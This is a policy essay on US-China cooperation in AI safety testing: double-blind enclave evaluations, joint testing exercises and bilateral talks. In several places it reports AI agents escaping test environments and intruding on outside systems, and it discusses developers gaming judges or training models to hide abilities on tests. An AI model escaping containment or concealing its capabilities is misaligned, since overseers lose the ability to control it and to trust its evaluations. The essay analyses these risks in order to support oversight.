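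If people rate a refusal above instructions for making a poison, the main model learns to refuse. But people also rate clear, correct answers above confused ones, so the same training makes the model more useful. A laboratory that taught a rival how to do this training well would probably improve the rival's products as well as their safety.

Tests can have the same effect. RAND warns that a developer could take a test of how well a model can help with cyberattacks and use it to train the model to do so. Suppose the test has 500 hacking tasks and a program that checks whether the model has completed each one. The developer runs the model 20 times on every task, which makes 10,000 attempts. If 5 per cent succeed, the developer has 500 examples of successful hacking to train the model on, without anyone having to write or mark them.

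Automation therefore makes a test easy to misuse as well as to run. Even a developer that never trains on the tasks can use the scores to choose between training methods. Anthropic's agents did this with safety benchmarks. Someone who wanted a more dangerous model could do the same with a test of dangerous abilities.

Joint testers might also study what happens inside a model. RAND reports that this kind of research, called mechanistic interpretability, has in a few cases inspired designs that need less computing power but are no safer. Such designs would be especially valuable to Chinese developers, because American export controls limit their access to advanced chips.

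These side effects help explain why RAND prefers risk management and incident reporting to technical subjects. A developer can report that an agent escaped from a test, what damage it did and how long it took to stop, without giving anyone a test to train on. Bucknall and colleagues similarly prefer protocols, but two of their paper's 22 authors worked at RAND, so the two views may not be independent.

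Following that advice would be safer for rivals, but incident reports cannot replace testing. They cover only failures that someone has noticed and is willing to disclose, and by then the harm may have happened. A test can find a failure before the public uses the model.

### What each part of a joint test reveals

In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) say a privacy problem exists when an outside evaluator needs information that a model's owner wants to keep private. The problem is mutual if the owner also needs information that the evaluator wants to keep private.

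An evaluator may need a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests, but the owner wants to keep that version to itself. The owner may want to see the test questions to check that the test is fair, but the evaluator worries that the questions will end up in the model's training data. If two countries tested each other's models, each would be both owner and evaluator, with both kinds of secret to protect.

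The table lists the parts of a joint test roughly from least to most sensitive, based on what a rival could do with each.

| Part of the test | What a rival could learn | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Test software | How to run a test | Low |
| Scoring method | What earns a good score | Low to moderate |
| Harmless questions | What to train on to pass the test | Low to moderate |
| Results | What a model can do and where it fails | Depends on the subject |
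| Weapons-related questions | What the testers know about weapons | High |
| Elicitation techniques | How to get more out of its own models | High |
| Access to the model | How the model works, and perhaps how to copy it | Highest |

Scoring methods and harmless questions are sensitive mainly because a test stops working when developers prepare for it. A developer that knows the judge's instructions can train a model to satisfy the judge without fixing the behaviour behind the score. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence that about half of the 31 models it examined had been trained on leaked test questions. A rival that learned the questions in a politeness test would gain no military advantage, but its scores on that test would mean little afterwards.

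Test results are hard to classify as safe or unsafe to share, because some reveal much more than others. If a Chinese laboratory learned that an American model flatters its users in 8 per cent of conversations, it could do little with the figure. A high hacking score for an unreleased model would reveal an ability that the American government might prefer to hide, which is one of the disclosures that worried Guest and Williams. Full transcripts give away more than scores, because a rival could train its own model on them, a technique called distillation.

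Test questions about weapons can be dangerous even without answers. A detailed question about one step in making a biological weapon shows that the testers think the step is important and difficult. So two countries that agreed to test for the same danger might still refuse to share their questions.

Access to the model is the most sensitive part of joint testing, and some forms of access reveal more than others. An evaluator who can only send messages and read the replies learns the least about how the model works. An evaluator who can also see the probabilities the model gives to each possible next word needs fewer repeated runs to get statistically reliable results, but outsiders may be able to use those probabilities to work out details of the model's design. Access to the model's weights and internal activity allows more powerful tests but also makes the model easier to steal.

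A rival could gain a great deal from learning how a model works. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a laboratory using methods 16 months out of date would need four times as much computing power as its rival to get the same result. An evaluator who learned the newer methods during a joint test could help the lagging laboratory close much of that gap.

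### Sharing less

The easiest way to avoid spreading dangerous abilities is to test only for behaviour that neither country wants, such as lying to users. But this leaves out tests for hacking and weapons, where a failure could do the most damage abroad.

Bucknall and colleagues suggest guarding against backdoors in jointly built verification tools by developing the tools in the open and offering large rewards for finding flaws. The two countries could do the same with shared test software. But reviewers may miss a well-hidden backdoor, and anyone can use public test software to improve a dangerous model. Publishing a judge model's weights would help less than publishing ordinary code, because people cannot find hidden behaviour by reading weights.

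Researchers can use stand-ins to prepare a test without revealing sensitive questions or models. One side supplies fake questions in the right format, and the other uses them to check that its software works. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) and Anthropic practised a confidential test with stand-ins in 2024. They used GPT-2, an old public model, and a public set of biology questions. The test itself took less than two hours.

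That exercise showed that a company and a government body could agree on a procedure and run it. OpenMined, the nonprofit that supplied the software, acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the exercise could not show whether either would trust the procedure with real secrets. A model's answers to stand-in questions are also little guide to how it would answer the real ones, so testers eventually have to use the real ones.

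Each country could instead test its own models at home and share only its methods. Neither would have to show the other a model or a dangerous question, which would protect most of the items near the bottom of the table. Elicitation techniques are an exception, since they are methods. If a laboratory withheld them, its partner's tests might miss some of what a model could do.

Each side would also find it hard to check the other's results. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne point out that an owner might submit one version of a model for testing and sell another, because the version that does best in a safety test may not be the one customers like most. They suggest giving every version an arbitrary identification number, which would not reveal how the model works. Outsiders would still need a way to confirm that the number belonged to the version in the test.

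A neutral host could check this. Singapore, for example, might run both countries' tests on its own computers and give each side only the results. But the host would then hold American and Chinese models as well as both sets of questions, so spies and thieves would have a strong reason to break in. Each country would also have to trust the host to resist pressure from the other.

### Hiding the model and the questions from each other

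In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test that hid a company's model from the evaluators and the evaluators' questions from the company. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that previously either the evaluator had to risk handing over the questions or the company had to risk handing over the model's weights.

The new method uses a secure enclave, a protected environment inside a computer. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory, so the company that runs the data centre cannot read it. The enclave also produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. If both sides have inspected the program, they can use the fingerprint to check that the enclave is running that same program before they send it their secrets.

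In the test Trask and colleagues describe, one side rents the enclave, which lets it switch the enclave off but gives it no other advantage. Both sides check the fingerprint. The company uploads the model and the code that runs it, and the evaluator uploads the questions and the code for the test. Each side reviews the other's code, and the enclave runs nothing until both have approved. It then sends the results to the recipients both sides have agreed on.

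If the code also contains secrets, its owner can black out parts of it, and the enclave guarantees that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list. None of those operations can send data out, so the other side can accept code it has not fully read.

AVERI, an American institute that works on AI auditing, used this method to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. The questions came from a reserve that no model had seen, and covered dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with private questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined says that neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and that Google could not see the questions or the answers.

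The pilot is good evidence that two organisations will trust an enclave with real secrets, but the conditions were favourable. AVERI went ahead knowing that it could not inspect everything, because some of Google's code was proprietary and would have taken too much work to replace. The model also fitted on a single graphics processor, whereas the largest models need many connected machines. Encryption adds less than 5 per cent to the computing work, but Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code reviews took a lot of human effort, and two rival governments would probably need more of both.

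The US government has shown interest in the method. NIST, the US standards institute, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect the secrets of both developers and the owners of test data. The work is meant to inform voluntary standards and does not depend on any agreement with China.

### Trusting the hardware

An enclave reduces the number of people each side has to trust, but not to zero. Trask and colleagues explain that the chip maker and the cloud provider could defeat the protection if they worked together. In the pilot, the hardware came from Intel and Nvidia. Google ran the cloud, owned the model and provided the service that checked the enclave's fingerprint.

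An evaluator in Singapore may consider it very unlikely that these three American companies would conspire to steal its questions. A Chinese evaluator would worry more, because all three have to obey the US government. Moving the computer to Singapore would put it under different guards, but the chips would still come from the same makers. If the US and China used Chinese chips instead, the Americans would have the same worry.

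Hiding more of the test also makes it harder to know whether the score is right. In the pilot, AVERI's staff read and judged the model's answers themselves. Rivals might not allow outsiders to read the answers, for fear of distillation. They could instead put a judge model inside the enclave and release only the score, but the two countries would need people to label some of the transcripts to correct the score for the judge's mistakes. They could agree to release a small random sample for this purpose, which would reveal less than releasing every transcript but leave more uncertainty about the judge's accuracy.

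Similar hardware could make it easier to trust tests that each country runs at home. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running a test in an enclave and publishing a signed result in a public register. Users could later confirm that they were talking to the audited model, so a company could not easily test one version and sell another. The researchers built a prototype but tested it on Llama 3.1, which anyone can download, rather than on a secret model.

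*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes devices that could prove a developer had run particular tests at regular intervals during training. A rival could then track a model's abilities as they developed, without seeing the model. Keeping the test questions secret would make it harder for a developer to train the model to hide its abilities on them. However, regular results might be worse than a single test for a government that wants to conceal its progress.

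In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) accept that many of the best technical solutions are not yet feasible, but argue that physical inspections of data centres can often replace them. For example, an inspector might check that nobody had tampered with the machine running a test. But governments would have to let a rival's inspectors, or someone both sides trusted, into some of their most closely guarded buildings.

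Even then, a country could submit one model for testing and keep another secret. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that some checks would miss AI systems that are not open to the public, including those used for cyberattacks, disinformation or unsafe research. To find such systems, inspectors would have to look for the computers that run them, which would reveal far more about a country than testing one model would.

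## What cooperation has been tried, and what forms it can take

Inspecting a rival's data centres is about the most demanding form that cooperation on AI safety could take. Friendly countries have already tried most of the much less demanding forms. The United States and China have held talks and agreed to hold more.

### From describing a practice to repairing code together

The table puts six forms of cooperation roughly in order of how closely the two sides have to work together.

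| Form | What each side has to share | Friendly states | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging practices | How it decides what to test, and when | Yes | Expected, but no published results by 21 November 2026 |
| Agreeing on test methods | Definitions, settings and scoring rules | Yes | No common method announced |
| Publishing tools | Code, with everyone | Yes | Yes, without any agreement |
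| Running the same test in parallel | Test questions and results | Yes | No official case announced |
| Testing one model together | Access to the model, and findings | Yes | No official case announced |
| Jointly repairing shared code | Details of unpatched flaws | Yes, mostly through open-source projects | Individual programmers only |

An exchange of practices involves only talking. For example, an American official might explain to a Chinese official how long before a release a laboratory starts testing, who can delay the release, and what the staff do if an agent escapes. The Chinese official would learn nothing about how any model works, but couldn't check whether American laboratories really do these things.

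Agreeing on methods takes more work, because small choices can change a score greatly. Suppose a model breaks into a practice computer in 20 per cent of its attempts. One country gives it one attempt at each task, while the other gives it ten and counts a success if any of them works. If the attempts are independent, the first country will report a 20 per cent success rate and the second about 89 per cent (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

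Publishing a tool requires no agreement. Chinese researchers can already download Inspect, Petri and the repair systems from DARPA's competition, and American researchers can download Chinese models and test them. But the publisher cannot choose who uses the tool.

When two teams run the same test in parallel, each uses its own computers and shares only the questions and the results. Testing one model together takes more cooperation, because its developer has to give both teams access. In 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 for their abilities in biology, hacking and software development. The two countries were already close intelligence partners, and the companies had agreed to take part.

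Joint repair comes last because both sides would know about a flaw in code they both use before it was fixed, and each would have to trust the other not to exploit it. In other ways it is one of the least demanding forms, since neither side has to open its own models or networks, and the former American officials in Kimmel's poll rated it among the most feasible topics. Programmers from both countries already repair open-source code together as individuals, as when the Alibaba researcher reported the Log4j flaw to its American maintainers. A project between governments would also need things like paid staff to write patches and a promise that neither country's spies would exploit the flaws before they were fixed.

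### What friendly governments learned from testing together

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The American member, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has also dropped the word "safety" from its name. China is not a member, but it has set up a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association.

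The network has run three joint testing exercises. In the first, in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model that anyone could download. They tested its academic knowledge, its abilities in several languages, and whether it invented details when it was supposed to rely on a supplied text. They mainly wanted to find out what makes joint testing difficult, and they learned less about Llama itself.

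Singapore led the second exercise, which the network completed in time for the Paris AI summit of February 2025. The teams translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two downloadable models in ten languages, including Malay, Kiswahili, Telugu, Mandarin and Cantonese. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. A judge model and people both assessed the answers.

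The safeguards held up better in some languages than in others, and the difference depended on the type of harm. The judge model and the human reviewers sometimes disagreed, and their level of agreement varied. For example, suppose someone asks in Malay how to find a stranger's home address, and the model first refuses but then describes a method. A judge that gives too much weight to the first sentence will record a refusal where a careful Malay speaker would record a failure. The participants concluded that translators need to adapt prompts to the local culture, testers should test a judge's instructions thoroughly before relying on them, and human reviewers need clearer guidelines.

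China took no part, although the ten languages included Mandarin and Cantonese. Institutions in China could have supplied many more native speakers to write prompts and check answers. Bucknall and colleagues had this sort of gap in mind when they said cooperation would be especially useful for testing in many languages.

The third exercise, in 2025, tested agents. One group, led by Singapore, tested whether they would leak sensitive information or help with fraud. Another, led by the UK, tested their ability to hack. The groups used tasks from public benchmarks, and again they were more interested in how to run such tests than in ranking the models. Even friendly governments had started with public material, and an American and a Chinese institute could do the same without revealing any secret test questions.

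Two teams can get different scores by chance. Suppose one team gives a model 200 questions and it answers 80 per cent of them safely. The other uses a different 200 questions of the same kind and gets 86 per cent. The 95 per cent margin of error on the difference is about 7 percentage points, so the 6-point gap could easily be chance. With 2,000 questions each, the margin would shrink to about 2 points, and the same gap would give the teams good reason to look for a difference in their methods. Rivals would need to agree beforehand on how many questions to use and how to choose them, because each may suspect the other of picking questions to get the score it wants.

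Testing a rival's model without its cooperation can make that suspicion worse. In September 2025 the American centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and reported that they were less secure than American ones. The centre didn't need the company's help, because anyone could download the models. The results may well be right, but a Chinese reader could take them for advertising because they came from an agency of the rival government.

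### Geneva, and the long wait for a second round

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, but issued no joint statement. The White House said that the two sides described their approaches to AI safety and risk, and that the Americans raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry said that the Chinese side wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, and objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI.

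The United States and China held no second round of talks under Biden, but he and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

AI cooperation came up again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the two presidents had agreed to talks between their governments on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* described technology as only lightly discussed at the summit. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) was more hopeful, arguing that the meeting had made the two countries' handling of AI more pragmatic. Nearly two months later, the governments had still announced few details of the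 talks, Chow reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026).

### What the governments agreed in September

China and the US held the first round of their AI dialogue in September, as part of trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry announced it along with progress on tariffs and on new trade and investment councils, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng chaired it, 聯合新聞網 reports.

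This arrangement has an advantage because Bessent and He meet often and can speak for their governments. But neither runs an agency that tests AI models, and a quarrel over tariffs could delay an exchange about safety.

Xi and Trump then met at the White House on 24 September. According to the official account from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi said the two countries should learn from each other's strengths in AI and "not guard against each other". He wanted them to prevent misuse together and keep AI under human control.

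After the visit, both governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another round by the end of November. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the Chinese version, and War on the Rocks (2026) quotes the American one. The two versions are almost the same, except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence", and neither defines "incident".

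### What followed Shenzhen

By 10 November, Bessent expected the next talks to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release. He said the dialogue should also "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times. Bessent is an American official and was giving a speech to an American audience, and China had not promised anything in public. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) pointed out that he left it unclear whether the incident channel was working yet.

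Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The account presents this as Xi's view, but it reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

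American officials described more definite results. Bessent said on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump told reporters the same day that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody had announced what these would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. The Chinese account mentions neither guardrails nor military operations, and the White House had not yet released its own when CNA published *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

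The two governments' publications on AI since Geneva don't mention using AI to test AI or to repair software, either in the agreed commitments or in the leaders' reported remarks. Bessent came closest in his speech when he spoke of testing models, but he didn't say what should do the testing. Experts who compared their testing practices would probably discuss judge models anyway, because laboratories now rely on them heavily. Software repair is less likely to come up, so negotiators would have to add it to the agenda deliberately.

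### Bringing in the experts

Several Chinese scholars want the talks to become technical soon. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested that the governments name the departments responsible, decide which incidents require notification, and arrange regular discussions between officials and technical experts. He added that several departments may have to coordinate because AI affects so many fields.

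His suggestions would address a weakness in the present arrangement. If an American agent broke into a Chinese server, a Treasury official could pass on the message but, unlike an engineer from the laboratory, would probably not know how to stop the agent. Engineers who had met before might also find it easier to believe each other, as American and Soviet specialists apparently did when they discussed nuclear safety.

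Zhou Bo, Sun's colleague at Tsinghua, expects less. "As long as China and the US are talking, that's a good thing," he told China Daily, though he also hopes for common rules if possible. Governments could hold such talks for years without exchanging any test methods.

### Doubts in Washington

An American sceptic could point to the slow pace of the talks. Six months after the May summit, the governments had held one round and scheduled another for 27 November, but had published no test method, list of contacts or definition of an incident. AI companies released several generations of models in that time, so an agreement about today's models could be out of date by the time the governments sign it. The delay does not show bad faith, since the United States also took months to decide what it wanted.

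Another worry is that China would learn more than it shared. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said in Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) that Chinese laboratories are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation", because they already struggle to win trust abroad. OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of their agents' break-ins, which Chinese officials can read. If Chinese laboratories keep their own failures quiet, Americans would provide most of the information at a meeting about incidents.

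Chinese companies sometimes respond when outsiders notice a problem. In October, a security research group with roots in California reported a "fleet" of agents linked to Tencent seeking information from a map app. Tencent's AI division replied that the activity came from evaluations of other companies' models, in which some agents had browsed the web in ways it had not intended. It found no evidence that anyone had deliberately chosen the target. American laboratories gave similar explanations when their own agents got out of test environments, so engineers on both sides may have similar mistakes to discuss.

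Trump's position has changed. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. In November he told CBS News that he didn't mind guardrails but did not want to put the United States "in a deep second position", and later that month he announced the joint guardrails. Chan thinks Trump is more willing to allow the talks because he is confident that America is ahead, according to The Straits Times. This fits Lieshout's argument that a state worries less about a partner's gains when it is much stronger. It also suggests that American support could fade if Chinese models caught up.

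Some former officials turn the sceptics' argument around and say the United States should talk because it will learn about China. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the American embassy in Beijing, said at an event in July that dialogue shows Washington where China is going with AI and where it succeeds and fails. Chow reports that she asked whether Americans wanted to lose the chance to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Her argument may persuade hawks in Washington, but it also gives Chinese officials who read it a good reason to send delegates who say very little.

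Congress could also limit what Trump can promise. His party lost both chambers in the November elections, and Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that this left him less able to keep his promises. Yun Sun of the Stimson Center, a think tank, expects hearings and investigations to complicate policy but thinks Trump's own preferences will still influence it, VOA reports. An exchange of practices would need no new law, so it would be easier than most promises for Trump to carry out and for a later president to drop.

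### Doubts in Beijing

Chinese writers suspect that American talk of safety is a way to hold China back. The pattern Geopolitechs described, in which the United States restricts others when it is well ahead, strengthens this suspicion. The Chinese delegation had already objected to American restrictions at the Geneva meeting about risk.

They gained more evidence in the week of the Shenzhen summit. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. The United States and nine partners had also signed a declaration on protecting sensitive AI technology and critical infrastructure. According to etnet's *美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架* (2026), the ten countries plan a joint working group on subjects including AI safety and resilience. Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry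 spokeswoman, replied that countries should not form closed and exclusive "small circles" in AI.

Five of the nine partners (Australia, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the UK) were also founding members of the testing network. The network began earlier and has a different purpose, but a Chinese official could conclude from this overlap that safety testing and the technology restrictions belong to a single American-led project. China is outside both groups, and Beijing would see an invitation to adopt the network's test methods as a request to follow rules it had no part in writing.

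Bessent sees no contradiction between competing with China and cooperating on safety. On 20 November he said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks, and that the agreement on military decisions had nothing to do with competition. A government can want both a lead and fewer accidents. But the Trump administration is behind both the chip restrictions and the safety talks, even though different departments run them, so the Chinese side has to guess which aim a particular proposal serves. A proposal that also placed a burden on the United States, such as a promise to report its own agents' intrusions, would be harder to dismiss as containment.

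### Building confidence without arms control

War on the Rocks argues that people should judge the talks as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate. Such measures would not limit what either country builds or change which is ahead, and nobody would enforce them. This makes them different from arms control, which the article considers unlikely for AI because a country could cheat on a treaty with little fear of detection, and neither country wants to accept limits on a technology whose military value it cannot yet judge. Nuclear powers have little interest even in older kinds of treaty, and New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

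The article's main precedent is the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. American officials used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. In 1987 the two countries agreed to add centres for communicating about nuclear risks, and in 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centres' work to crises in computer networks. On 31 October 2016, President Obama used the hotline to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election.

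A channel for AI incidents could work similarly. Suppose an American laboratory discovers that an agent under test has uploaded a malicious software package, which is now running on a computer in Shenzhen. The message to Beijing would need to give the package's name, the time of the upload and instructions for removing it, none of which reveals how the model works.

China could check whether the instructions worked, but not whether the upload was an accident, because a government that had planned the attack could send the same apology. The instructions would still give China a reason to believe part of the message. A spy who explained how to remove his own malware would lose the access he had gained, so the sender probably does want the intrusion to end, even if it is lying about how it began.

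Confidence-building has a mixed record. Governments can leave voluntary arrangements easily, as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement. Diplomats may also come to value the meetings more than the results. War on the Rocks argues that even a broken habit can be useful, because the change can serve as an early warning. The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking required more of the two governments, since each promised to stop something the other could not reliably observe.

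Most of the article's examples concern war, so it supports the incident channel better than joint testing. The channel still lacks the details that would make it useful. The Straits Times reports that Stephen Wu, an investor who commented on the plan for AFP, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion using AI or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. The Tencent agents are a good test case because they did no reported damage and were looking for information from a map app, so China might see no reason to notify anyone. But an American company that noticed a fleet of unknown agents from China would want to know within hours whether they were part of a test.
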